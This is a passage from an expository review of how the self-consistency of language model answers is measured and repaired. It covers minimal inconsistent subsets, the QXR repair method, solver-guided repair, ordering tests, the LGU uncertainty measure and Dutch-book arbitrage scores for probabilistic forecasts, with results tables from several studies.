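- c: Cal is taller than Ann

Any two of the three statements can be true together, so an accurate rater should give every pair a 10. The resulting coherence graph has three positive constraints. Accepting all three statements satisfies every constraint, so W/W* is 1. But the statements can't all be true, because a and b together imply that Ann is taller than Cal, which contradicts c.

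### Minimal inconsistent subsets

A minimal inconsistent subset is a set of statements that can't all be true, but if we remove any one of them, the rest can be. The three height statements are an example. If we add "Dee owns a bicycle", the larger set is still inconsistent, but it isn't minimal, because the statements left after removing the one about the bicycle still can't all be true.

The clause "not a, or not b, or not c" rules out this conflict. It is false only when the model accepts all three statements, and a weighted MaxSAT solver can use it alongside shorter clauses. Clauses about two statements can't replace it, because a clause about only a and b would rule out at least one of the four combinations of verdicts on them, even though each combination is consistent with some verdict on c.

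Longer clauses are also less likely to be violated by chance. Answers chosen by coin toss violate a clause about three statements only one time in eight, so they satisfy 7/8 of the weight of such clauses on average. Counting only the rules that apply lowers this baseline too. The rule "if a and b, then not c" applies only when the model accepts both a and b, and a coin toss for c then satisfies it half the time.

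Checking every subset of statements quickly becomes impractical, since 30 statements have 435 pairs, 4,060 triples and more than a billion subsets in all. But checking only subsets up to a fixed size can miss contradictions. If 30 people stand in a circle and each is described as taller than the next, the 30 statements are inconsistent, but any 29 of them can be true together.

*Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that conflicts of this kind exist at many sizes. One case of the proof amounts to putting four people in three rooms and claiming, for each of the six pairs, that the two people are in different rooms. Any five of these claims can be true together, but not all six.

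### How much conflict, and where

A score measures how much conflict there is, but correcting the answers requires knowing which ones conflict. Suppose the model also accepts d, "Cal is taller than Dee", and e, "Dee is taller than Ann". The answers now contain two minimal inconsistent subsets, {a, b, c} and {a, b, d, e}. If each becomes a clause, the model violates both and its satisfied share is 0/2, even though withdrawing either a or b alone would remove both contradictions.

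To restore consistency, a deletion must remove at least one statement from every minimal inconsistent subset. Computer scientists call such a selection a hitting set, and finding the smallest one is NP-hard. When the deletion is as small as possible, the remaining statements imply that the deleted ones are false. If a is deleted, for instance, b and c imply that Ben is taller than Ann. For yes-or-no verdicts, the smallest deletion is therefore the same size as the repair distance.

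A set is consistent exactly when it contains no minimal inconsistent subset. For the properties that a relation such as "taller than" can have, *A Catalogue of Properties of Binary Relations* (2026) lists seventeen minimal inconsistent sets and six maximal consistent ones, to which no further property can be added without contradiction. Either list is enough to tell whether a given combination is possible.

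### How QXR finds a conflict

He and colleagues' system, QXR (Query-eXplain-and-Repair), finds minimal inconsistent subsets without any written rules. It shows a language model a group of claims and asks only whether they are consistent. The procedure is a loop:

1. QXR asks about the whole set, and stops if the model judges it consistent.
2. If not, it searches for one minimal inconsistent subset.
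3. It deletes a claim from that subset and starts again.

The search uses QuickXplain, an algorithm from 2004 that splits the claims in half and searches one half while keeping the other as background. It keeps the other half because a conflict may involve claims from both. For example, a, b, c and the bicycle statement might be split into {a, b} and {c, bicycle}. With the second half as background, removing either a or b makes the set consistent, so both are part of the conflict. QuickXplain then keeps a and b as background and searches the second half. It finds that c is also part of the conflict but the bicycle statement isn't, because a, b and c conflict without it.

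With a perfect judge, the number of questions needed to find a conflict of k claims among n grows at most in proportion to k log n. He and colleagues also prove a lower limit. If exactly one conflict of three claims is hidden among 30, any method that always finds it needs at least 12 yes-or-no questions in the worst case, compared with 4,060 checks to test every triple.

QXR doesn't always find the smallest set of claims to delete. When it treats all the claims as one group, as in the experiments, it finds one conflict per round and deletes one of its members. In the example with five height statements, it might find {a, b, c} and delete c, then find {a, b, d, e} and have to delete a second statement, although deleting a alone would have resolved both conflicts.

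### What QXR preserved

He and colleagues built test sets from two fact-checking collections. The sets from VitaminC, which is based on Wikipedia revisions, each have 24 to 32 claims, with two to six contradictions inserted. The sets from FEVER each have 20 to 62 claims and pieces of evidence, and some of their conflicts overlap. The baseline was a single prompt asking the same model for the largest consistent subset. The table shows how many of the claims worth keeping each method kept, as a percentage.

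| Model | VitaminC, one prompt | VitaminC, QXR | FEVER, one prompt | FEVER, QXR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 85.4 | 97.5 | 80.5 | 97.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87.7 | 98.3 | 83.3 | 97.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.7 | 95.7 | 90.1 | 94.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.4 | 96.8 | 98.4 | 95.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.0 | 99.0 | 82.1 | 98.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.6 | 99.5 | 97.5 | 98.0 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 60.3 | 97.8 | 78.0 | 99.0 |

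QXR clearly discards fewer good claims, but a method that deleted nothing would score 100% on this measure, so precision, the share of kept claims that belong in the consistent set, matters too. The average set in VitaminC has 28 claims and needs only about four deletions, so deleting nothing would give a precision of about 86%. QXR's precision was between 94% and 99%. On F1, which combines the two measures, deleting nothing would score about 92%, higher than the single prompt scored with six of the seven models. QXR scored 96% to 98%.

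The precision figures also imply that QXR left some contradictions in place. Sonnet 4's precision of 93.8% means roughly 1.6 surplus claims per set, so about 1.6 of the four contradictions survived, compared with about 0.4 for Opus 4.6. By the same estimate, the single prompt left fewer contradictions than QXR with every model except Opus 4.6. QXR's loop ends as soon as the model judges the remaining claims consistent, so any conflict the model overlooks in a long list stays in the set.

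Part of the difference may come from the format, since the single prompt required the model to copy out every claim it kept, while QXR needed only a one-word verdict. Opus 4.6's precision with the single prompt was 65.4%, lower than if it had deleted nothing, which suggests some of its responses failed for reasons other than excessive caution.

QXR's advantage was less consistent on RAMDocs, a collection of retrieved documents that give conflicting answers. F1 rose from 72% to 86% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 86% to 90% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but fell from 88% to 87% with Sonnet 4.5.

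These experiments provide little evidence about conflicts like the one between the height statements. Every contradiction inserted into the VitaminC sets is between two claims, so checking all the pairs would have found them. He and colleagues didn't compare QXR with pairwise checking because pairwise checks can't guarantee consistency in general and need 435 calls for 30 claims. They also counted deleting either claim in a conflicting pair as correct, so the results don't show whether QXR kept the true one.

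He and colleagues acknowledge that a model's judgments may be noisy or even non-monotonic, meaning that the model might call a set inconsistent and then call a larger set that contains it consistent. They also note that the number of conflicts can grow exponentially and that their test sets are of moderate size. They warn that automatic deletion could suppress valid minority evidence when sources disagree for good reasons. One of their suggestions is to give each claim its own deletion penalty, so that the system prefers to remove claims from less reliable sources.

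### Contradictions across questions about one case

A solver can locate conflicts more reliably than a language model if the claims are already in logical form. This is how Salla and colleagues test answers to several questions about one set of premises, or "case file". They measure more than revision cost. Suppose a model answers five questions in order, and its third answer is the first to conflict with the premises and earlier answers:

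- The set counts as inconsistent.
- The prefix score is 2/5, because the answers are consistent after the first and second questions but not after the third, fourth or fifth.
- The contradiction density is 1/5, because one answer turned a consistent set into an inconsistent one.

The prefix score distinguishes a model that contradicts itself early from one that does so only at the end. When DeepSeek-R1 answered each question separately, its average prefix score was 0.70, and 56% of its complete sets were consistent. Across the five models that Salla and colleagues tested most fully, 46% to 56% of sets were consistent. A majority vote over 20 samples raised this share to between 53% and 63%, and solver-guided repair raised it to between 88% and 94%.

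Solver-guided repair relies on an "unsat core", a group of conflicting answers that the solver identifies for the model. The core may contain more answers than are needed to produce the conflict, but it narrows the search. The system gives priority to revisions that withdraw the fewest earlier answers and, among those, to revisions that leave the current answer unchanged. After two failed repair attempts, it changes the current answer to "unknown".

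Salla and colleagues tested how much each part contributes. The percentages are averages over the five models, and time is relative to answering without a solver.

| Version | Consistent sets | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No solver | 52% | 77% | 1.00 |
| Solver check, with conflicting answers changed to "unknown" | 84% | 78% | 1.29 |
| Model retries without seeing the core | 88% | 79% | 1.42 |
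| Model revises after seeing the core | 91% | 81% | 1.51 |

Most of the gain in consistency comes from detecting that a conflict exists. Telling the model where the conflict lies adds three points of consistency and two of accuracy. Majority voting took longer than any of these versions, about 2.6 times as long as answering once.

The measure doesn't isolate contradictions between answers, because a single answer can make the whole set inconsistent. This happens, for example, if the premises imply that a meeting is on Monday and the model answers that they contradict this. A conflict depends on several answers only if each answer is compatible with the premises on its own. For example, a room might have space for only one of two meetings, and the model might answer separately that the premises imply each meeting is there. Salla and colleagues conclude that many failures are contradictions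 across questions and not isolated errors, but their figures don't separate the two. Counting the cores that contain only one answer would separate them.

Translation errors are another concern, as a manual check found that about 93% of the logical translations were correct. If that rate holds for each answer independently, about 30% of five-answer sets contain at least one mistranslation. Salla and colleagues report that the errors they found made the system fall back on "unknown", which would keep sets consistent without making the answers more informative.

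Some of the reporting is also unclear. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy without a solver is 80% in one table and 68% in another. One passage describes using a solver to check the correct labels for 50 case files, while others describe checking all 390. These discrepancies cast more doubt on the smaller differences between versions than on the large effect of the solver check.

### Dates, places and family trees

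Contradictions about order are easier to find, because every minimal inconsistent subset is a cycle like the one in the height example. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* tested 12 models from 2024 and 2025, all well behind current ones, on comparisons of this kind. The researchers asked which of two artworks came out first, which of two people was born first, and where one American city or state lies relative to another. They asked about every pair in both orders, so 20 objects required 380 questions.

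If the model is asked about every pair of objects, no contradiction appears only in a large set of answers. When the answers contain a long cycle, the answer about any two of its members that aren't neighbours creates a shorter one. Repeating this leads to a cycle of two or three answers. For 20 objects, checking the 190 pairs and 1,140 triples is therefore enough to tell whether the answers are consistent.

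To measure how inconsistent they are, the researchers arrange the objects in an order that fits most of the answers and count the answers that go against it:

inconsistency = answers against the order / (N(N − 1)/2),

where N is the number of objects. Finding the best order is NP-hard, so they use an approximate one, and the score is an upper bound on the true inconsistency. With the best order, it can't exceed 100%, because any answer that goes against an order fits the reverse order. The table gives percentages for some of the models.

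| Model | Artworks | Older historical figures | Recent figures | US states, east–west | US states, north–south |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.7 | 9.5 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| GPT-4o | 4.2 | 13.7 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| o4-mini | 14.7 | 14.7 | 3.7 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.9 | 25.9 | 27.0 | 88.2 | 24.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 21.2 | 57.1 | 63.0 | 79.5 | 79.0 |

A model that gives the same answer to every question does badly on this test, unlike on two-way constraints and one-way rules. If it always answers "before", it puts A before B and B before A, so it scores 100%, the worst possible score. The researchers found that some models preferred one answer regardless of the question, and that many confused negative longitudes, which may account for some of the high east–west scores. But a model that reversed east and west every time would be perfectly consistent, so the mistakes must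 have been irregular.

In the family-tree test, the models were given ten relationships among 11 people in four generations and had to infer the rest. Because the ten relationships determine the whole tree, the reported figures are error rates, not counts of contradictions. They ranged from 2% for o4-mini to 84% for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, with 10% for DeepSeek-R1. Some errors did contradict each other. For example, DeepSeek-R1 inferred that one person, E, was Z's great-grandfather and X's grandmother, when E was the grandfather of both.

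The researchers tried two ways to correct the comparisons. The graph-based method treats each answer as an arrow between two objects. Every cycle lies inside a group of objects that can all reach one another by following arrows, so the method finds these groups. It then puts the objects in order and reverses the arrows that point backwards.

The energy-based method gives each object a position on a line and moves the positions to fit the answers. In terms of heights, an answer that i is taller than j has an energy of

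max(0, 1 − (x_i − x_j)),

which is zero if i is at least one unit above j. The program adds up the energy of all the answers and lowers the total by gradient descent, moving each position a little at a time. For a, b and c alone, the total can't fall below 3. Putting all three people at the same height gives 1 + 1 + 1, while putting Ann at 2, Ben at 1 and Cal at 0 gives 0 + 0 + 3. The method can't choose between these arrangements, so it needs further answers to show which of the three is out of line.

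The energy-based method works well if enough of the answers are correct. When the researchers took the true order of the US states and reversed a few of the comparisons at random, it recovered almost the whole order. After graph-based correction, the answers of GPT-4o and the small Qwen2-7B both produced perfectly consistent maps, but GPT-4o's was recognisable as the United States while Qwen2-7B's was close to random.

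Inconsistency scores from the two methods had a correlation of 0.98. But the energy-based method didn't always find a good order. It gave DeepSeek-V2-Lite a score of 112% for recent figures, and reversing the order it found would have brought the score below 100%.

Accurate recall wasn't enough to make the comparisons consistent. After training on the states' coordinates, Llama 3 8B recalled 96% of them correctly, but its inconsistency when comparing states was still 33%.

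QXR depends on a model noticing that a set of claims is inconsistent, and a further test measured how often models do this. The researchers gave models contradictory relations among fictional places and asked them either to infer where one place lay relative to another or to point out the contradiction. GPT-4o pointed it out 15% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 58% and o4-mini 99%. Models of about the same date therefore differed widely in how reliably they judged whole sets of claims.

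### Answers that differ without conflicting

A more thorough search for conflicts can also produce more false alarms. For example, a model asked several times where an event took place might answer "in France" half the time and "in Paris" the other half. These answers differ, but both can be true.

Semantic entropy, a common measure of a model's uncertainty, doesn't distinguish between answers that contradict each other and compatible answers that differ in detail. It groups sampled answers that mean the same thing and computes −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of answers in each group. An even split between "in France" and "in Paris" scores 0.69, the same as an even split between "in Paris" and "in Rome". *SeSE* (2025) makes a related criticism of measures based on symmetric similarity, since entailment often runs in only one direction.

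Dong, Liu and colleagues (2027), in *Beyond Semantic Equivalence*, first released in July 2026, propose Logical Graph Uncertainty (LGU) to deal with this. An inference model compares the answers and finds which entail or contradict each other. LGU then keeps only the most specific answers, those that no other answer entails. Each of these gets its own share plus the shares of all the answers it entails, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. The score is

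LGU = (1 + I) × H,

where H is the entropy of the rescaled shares and I is the proportion of pairs among the most specific answers that are incompatible. The table applies this to some simple cases.

| Sampled answers | Semantic entropy | H | I | LGU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris 50%, France 50% | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Paris 50%, Rome 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1 | 1.39 |
| Paris 40%, France 40%, Rome 20% | 1.05 | 0.50 | 1 | 1.00 |
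| France 80%, Paris 10%, Lyon 10% | 0.64 | 0.69 | 1 | 1.39 |

The first two rows show the intended improvement, but the last row shows a new kind of false alarm. All the answers agree on France, and only a fifth of them name a city, yet LGU is as high as it is for an even split between Paris and Rome. This happens because "France" counts fully towards both "Paris" and "Lyon", although it doesn't support either city in particular.

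Dong and colleagues tested LGU on four sets of questions, using eight open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, which are small or old by current standards. They report how often an incorrect answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a correct one, where 0.5 is chance.

| Questions | Falcon-7B-instruct, semantic entropy | Falcon-7B-instruct, LGU | Qwen3-32B, semantic entropy | Qwen3-32B, LGU |
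|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.824 | 0.849 | 0.866 | 0.862 |
| SQuAD (general knowledge) | 0.667 | 0.714 | 0.703 | 0.743 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 0.678 | 0.726 | 0.721 | 0.783 |
| Natural Questions (web searches) | 0.681 | 0.752 | 0.748 | 0.796 |

The margins of error are about four to six points either way, so few of the individual differences are convincing, but most favour LGU. The gains tended to be larger where more of the questions produced answers that entailed one another. LGU was slightly behind semantic entropy in a few cases, such as Qwen3-32B on TriviaQA, although Dong and colleagues claim that it never does worse. It was only marginally ahead of kernel language entropy, which uses degrees of similarity between answers, with an average rank of 1.54 compared with 1.63 on the measure in the table.

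LGU depends on the inference model, and Dong and colleagues checked whether that model's labels were consistent with each other. In 97.0% of the 4,863 cases where it labeled A as entailing B and B as entailing C, it also labeled A as entailing C. In 92.8% of the 5,339 cases where it labeled A as contradicting B, it also labeled B as contradicting A. These checks don't show whether the labels are correct.

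LGU also checks only pairs of statements for incompatibility, so it would miss the conflict between the three statements about Ann, Ben and Cal. This is probably a minor weakness for short answers to a single question, where two different cities or dates usually exclude each other directly. It would matter more for long answers, which Dong and colleagues leave to future work because claims in one answer are hard to match with those in another.

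## Answers given as probabilities

A model that answers "70%" instead of "yes" can contradict itself to a greater or lesser degree. If it gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow and a 50% chance of no rain, the two chances add up to 120%, 20 points more than the required 100%. Constraints on probabilities are equations and inequalities, so the natural measure of a conflict is how far the answers are from satisfying them.

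### Constraints as equations and inequalities

Write P(A) for the probability that a model gives to statement A, and P(X | Z) for the probability it gives to X on the assumption that Z is true. These are the most common constraints:

| Relation | Constraint |
|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 |
| One-way rule, "if A then B" | P(A) ≤ P(B) |
| Conjunction | P(A) + P(B) − 1 ≤ P(A and B) ≤ the smaller of P(A) and P(B) |
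| Total probability | P(X) = P(Z) × P(X given Z) + P(not Z) × P(X given not Z) |

For example, if P(A) = 0.7 and P(B) = 0.6, then P(A and B) must be between 0.3 and 0.6, so an answer of 0.65 is too high by 0.05. When every probability is 0 or 1, the first two constraints are the same as the negation rules and one-way rules for yes-or-no verdicts.

Rules with exceptions no longer need a weight. "Most birds fly" becomes a conditional probability, such as P(flies | bird) = 0.9 for an animal picked at random. This is compatible with P(flies | penguin) = 0, so the penguin example no longer contains a conflict.

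These constraints differ from the semantic loss, which treats verdicts as independent random draws. Suppose a model gives probability 0.5 to a statement and 0.5 to its negation. These probabilities are consistent because they add up to 1. The semantic loss still penalises them, because exactly one of the two statements would come out true in only half of the independent draws.

### The Dutch-book argument

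The classic reason for wanting a set of probabilities to obey these equations is that someone could exploit a violation by betting. The argument uses tickets that pay 1 if a statement is true and nothing if it is false. If a model gives a statement a probability of 0.7, its fair price for the ticket is 0.7, and it should accept that price whether buying or selling.

Suppose that P(A) = 0.7 and P(not A) = 0.5. A bettor sells the model a ticket on A for 0.7 and a ticket on "not A" for 0.5. The model pays 1.2 and gets back exactly 1, because exactly one of the tickets must pay, so it loses 0.2 whether or not A is true. That is 0.2 per unit staked on each statement, or 0.1 per unit of total stake, and both conventions are in use. If the probabilities had added up to 0.8, the bettor would have bought both tickets from the model instead.

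The same trick works for inequalities. If a model gives 0.8 to "Pip is a penguin" and 0.6 to "Pip is a bird", the bettor sells it the penguin ticket, buys the bird ticket from it and keeps the 0.2 difference. If Pip is a penguin, both tickets pay 1 and the payments cancel out. If Pip is some other bird, only the bird ticket pays, and the bettor gains another 1.

A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. *Dutch Book Arguments*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a theorem that one exists whenever betting prices violate the axioms of probability. Conversely, if all the prices come from a single probability distribution, every bet has an expected gain of zero under that distribution, so no combination of bets can guarantee a loss. On this argument, inconsistent probabilities are defective whatever the facts are, because their holder would lose in every outcome.

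A language model has no money to lose, and it may not act on the probabilities it states. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this with medical diagnosis in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. If the stated probability reflected everything the model was relying on, also knowing the decision shouldn't improve predictions of the true diagnosis. It did improve them, but only slightly for the strongest models. Treating a strong model's stated probability as its betting price is therefore a reasonable approximation, at least in tasks like these. Even where it isn't, the guaranteed loss still measures how inconsistent the answers are.

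### How many violations, or how large

When answers are probabilities, measuring the share of constraints a model satisfies requires a tolerance, and the choice of tolerance can decide which model looks better. Suppose two models each answer ten questions and their negations, so the two probabilities in each pair should add up to 1. The first model's pairs all add up to 1.01. Nine of the second model's pairs add up to exactly 1, but the tenth adds up to 1.5. The second model scores higher if the tolerance is zero, and the first scores higher if it is 0.02.

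| Measure | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Share satisfied exactly | 0/10 | 9/10 |
| Share satisfied within 0.02 | 10/10 | 9/10 |
| Average violation | 0.01 | 0.05 |

If a score counts violated constraints without a tolerance, missing a constraint by 0.01 counts as much as missing it by 0.5. A model that misses every constraint by 0.01 then gets the worst possible score, even though the misses may be due to rounding. A tolerance can exclude such small misses, but a miss just above it, such as 0.03, still counts as much as a miss of 0.5. Averaging the sizes of the violations avoids this problem because it needs no cutoff.

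*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, September 2026) shows how little exact counting can tell. The study examined 12 open models from 2024 and early 2025, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. It used truth probes rather than asking the models for probabilities. The probes gave each statement, and each conditional of the form "Given x, P", a probability of being true, false or neither. The study then checked whether the probabilities for x, P and the conditional were compatible.

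At most 0.21% of the pairs were exactly compatible for any model and subject. Yet the probabilities were usually close. The median adjustment needed to make them compatible was 1.5 percentage points for the locations of cities, 5.2 for the uses of medicines and 6.2 for the meanings of words. (These are root-mean-square adjustments across the nine probabilities in each pair.)

Exact compatibility is so rare partly because of how the test works. In the logic that Dies and colleagues use, "Given x, P" is true whenever P is true and x isn't false. The conditional's probability can therefore be lower than P's, but by no more than the probability that x is false. They only used statements x that the model didn't disbelieve, so this margin is often narrow. If x has a 2% chance of being false, the probe's probability for the conditional has to fall within a range of 2 percentage points. They also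 trained separate probes for statements and conditionals, so some of the mismatch may come from the probes rather than the model.

Dies and colleagues mainly wanted to measure how well a belief holds up alongside the model's other beliefs. The graded stability of a belief P is the share of statements x for which the probability of P given x stays above a threshold. Beliefs about cities had an average stability of 0.88 in the median model, compared with 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for word meanings. The researchers then paired beliefs of equal probability and had a simulated user dispute them. On average, the model's confidence moved more for the less stable belief in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, though the difference was clearly distinguishable from zero in only 11 of those. They warn that small corrections to the probabilities could still change stability considerably, because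 it is the share of statements that pass a cutoff.

### Consistency checks for forecasters

These measures are useful for forecasting because nobody can yet check a forecast for 2028 against the outcome. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) found that models deviated from the rules of probability in much the same systematic ways as people. Later that year, in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) built an automated test with ten kinds of constraint, including the four above.

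Their measure is also a bettor's guaranteed profit, but the bettor trades in a market that charges more for moving a price near 0 or 1. For a statement with probability p and a negation with probability q, the profit is

−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

The profit is 0.043 for 0.7 and 0.5. It is 0.010 for 0.5 and 0.6, and 0.057 for 0.89 and 0.01, although both pairs miss a sum of 1 by 0.1. Paleka and colleagues wanted this difference because a probability of 1% that should be 11% is a more serious error than one of 50% that should be 40%. They also wanted a measure that rises smoothly, since a forecaster that gives a candidate 48% in one run and 50% in the next isn't useless. To count failures, however, they used a cutoff of 0.01, about the profit from 0.5 and 0.6.

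OpenAI's o1-mini, a leading reasoning model at the time, exceeded the cutoff on 58% of the negation checks and 24% of the conjunction checks on questions from forecasting sites. More consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate. Paleka and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Over all ten checks, the correlation between inconsistency and the Brier score was 0.62 on the questions from forecasting sites and 0.49 on questions made from news articles. The correlation varied greatly between checks, from 0.92 and 0.71 for a check on conditional probabilities to 0.60 on one set and −0.36 on the other for the negation check. All of these correlations are fairly uncertain because there were so few forecasters.

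Paleka and colleagues had less success when they tried to repair the forecasts by replacing a model's answers with the consistent ones that the bettor would choose. This improved consistency on the checks used for the repair, but it didn't reliably improve consistency on the other checks or accuracy. They also point out that a forecaster can pass the negation, paraphrase and total-probability checks by answering 50% to everything, much as constant answers can satisfy yes-or-no constraints. That forecaster would fail the conditional check, because 0.5 × 0.5 isn't 0.5.

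Forecasting systems have improved greatly since then. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best systems now equal or beat top human forecasters on traditional questions, but lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges.

### The largest guaranteed profit

Separate checks can miss conflicts that involve many statements at once. A bettor who can combine bets on all of them misses nothing. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposed evaluating models this way without knowing any outcomes, and Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, put it into practice in September. They list every combination of outcomes that is logically possible, and a linear program finds the bets with the largest profit in the worst case, per unit of total stake:

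arbitrage profit = the largest value, over all sets of bets, of the smallest payoff over all possible outcomes.

The profit also equals the smallest adjustment that would make the probabilities consistent, measured by the largest change to any one of them. For 0.7 and 0.5, the profit is 0.1, and lowering each probability by 0.1 gives 0.6 and 0.4. In one of Andrews and Sarkar's examples, a model gave 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two ranges of stock returns, and 0.8167 to the two ranges combined. The combined probability exceeds the sum of the other two by 0.0334. The profit is a third of that, 0.011, because the bettor must spread the stake over three bets.

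Profit therefore measures the worst conflict, not the number of conflicts. If a model gives 0.7 to a statement and 0.5 to its negation, the profit is 0.1, and it is still 0.1 if the model does this for ten unrelated statements. Profit also can't fall when questions are added, so scores are comparable only for the same set of questions.

Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models for the probability that a stock's return the next day would fall in various ranges, using 100 combinations of stock and date. They put each of the 14 questions for a stock in a separate session. The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, a factor of about 100. Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The two rankings were nonetheless very similar, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Most of the detailed experiments used GPT-OSS-120B, the most consistent of the 15:

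- Asking all 14 questions in one prompt reduced the profit almost to zero.
- Averaging five answers to each question helped only a little, because 95% of the answers were the same all five times.
- Adding a company headline made the answers less consistent, and so did instructions on how to forecast.
- Irrelevant remarks could raise the profit about tenfold. One of the worst was a note from the user that "my gut says the probability is around 70%".

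If the remark about 70% pulls the answers to both a question and its negation towards 70%, the two probabilities add up to more than 1, which is inconsistent.

Other models also do much better when they can see their earlier answers. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and the older Qwen2.5-32B about future events. When each question had its own chat, more than half of the sets of answers allowed a Dutch book for nearly every combination of model and constraint. When all the questions were in one chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one set in 30 for Gemma. Filbry and colleagues infer that the models can apply the rules of probability but lack a set of beliefs that persists across conversations. The rates count every set that allows a Dutch book, however small the profit, so some of the violations may be trivial.

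Part of the problem may lie in how models learn. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) gives a simple example in which two authors write the training data. One asserts A, the other denies it, and each has a recognisable style. A passage in the first style has a 70% chance of being by the first author, and a passage in the second style has a 30% chance. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give A a probability of 0.7 when a question is in the first style and 0.3 when it is in the second. A bettor can then sell a ticket on A at 0.7, buy one at 0.3 and keep 0.4 whether or not A is true. More data wouldn't help, because the training objective never compares the two answers.

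To make the probabilities more consistent, Dragonevskiy trains the model against a bettor and adds the bettor's profit to the training loss. The bettor can use only small groups of statements, because checking a whole set of probabilities for consistency is NP-complete. In models of up to 7 billion parameters, this training cut the bettor's profit from negations by a factor of about 100. But half of the runs ended with uninformative answers until Dragonevskiy added a term that rewarded calibration. The 7-billion-parameter model left the bettor almost no profit, but it was almost completely confident on most questions. A model that gives every statement a probability of 0 or 1 can be perfectly consistent and badly overconfident, so reports of low profit should also include how confident the answers were.

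### Total probability in seven models

The hardest constraints to satisfy may be those that involve something the model has to work out for itself. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven recent models on the law of total probability in October 2026. In one problem, three sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and the model sees how often each source has been right before. One of the sources, the Vigoum Gazette, may be careful or careless. Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate conversation:

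| Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Will the plant close? | 0.307 |
| Is the Gazette careful? | 0.258 |
| Is it careless? | 0.742 |
| Will the plant close, given that the Gazette is careful? | 0.114 |
| Will it close, given that the Gazette is careless? | 0.374 |

The last four answers imply that the first should be 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Other problems involved diagnosing a faulty machine or checking a claim made up of several parts. Some gave every number needed, while others used only words such as "usually".

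Potash measured the gap between the direct answer and the combined one in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), so that a move from 1% to 2% counts about as much as a move from 33% to 50%. If a model's direct answer were 0.40 and its other answers implied 0.307, the gap would be 0.41. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

A gap can also come from unstable answers. Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings to separate instability from persistent inconsistency. A gap is persistent if it stays on one side of zero across the wordings and noise if it scatters around zero. The asterisks mark persistent gaps that are statistically distinguishable from zero.

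| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Noise from rewording | Average error of direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08* | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27* | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28* | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35* | 0.64 | 0.50 |

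The average gap varies about 4.5-fold. For the two best models it amounts to less than 2 percentage points. Gemini and GLM have the same average gap, but more of Gemini's persists, so asking again and averaging would help GLM more. (The persistent gap can exceed the average gap because it is a root mean square, which gives large gaps more influence, and because it comes from a smaller set of questions.)

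Nearly all of the inconsistency came from the harder problems. When the simpler problems gave every number, no model's average gap exceeded 0.055. On claims with several parts and only verbal evidence, the average gap reached 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. The models' probabilities for "careful" and "careless" nearly always added up to about 1, which was the simplest check, so a test limited to negation would have missed most of these failures.

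Longer reasoning was not associated with smaller gaps. GPT-6.1 Sol used about 400 tokens of reasoning per answer and DeepSeek about 16,900. This comparison is loose because the models ran at different effort settings, but Potash also found no relation when comparing the same model's reasoning length across different wordings of a question.

Within every model, larger gaps went with larger errors in the direct answer, with rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62. The average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large when the gap was above 0.5 as when it was 0.1 or less. Potash concludes that persistent inconsistency is a sign of error. The evidence supports a slightly different claim, because these gaps came from a single wording and so include noise as well as any persistent inconsistency.

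Potash notes that some of this relation is automatic. If the direct and combined answers are 0.5 apart, their errors must add up to at least 0.5. A large gap is still a useful warning when nobody knows the correct answer, but it doesn't show which answer is less accurate. When the gap was large, the combined answer was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini but only 28% of the time for Haiku.

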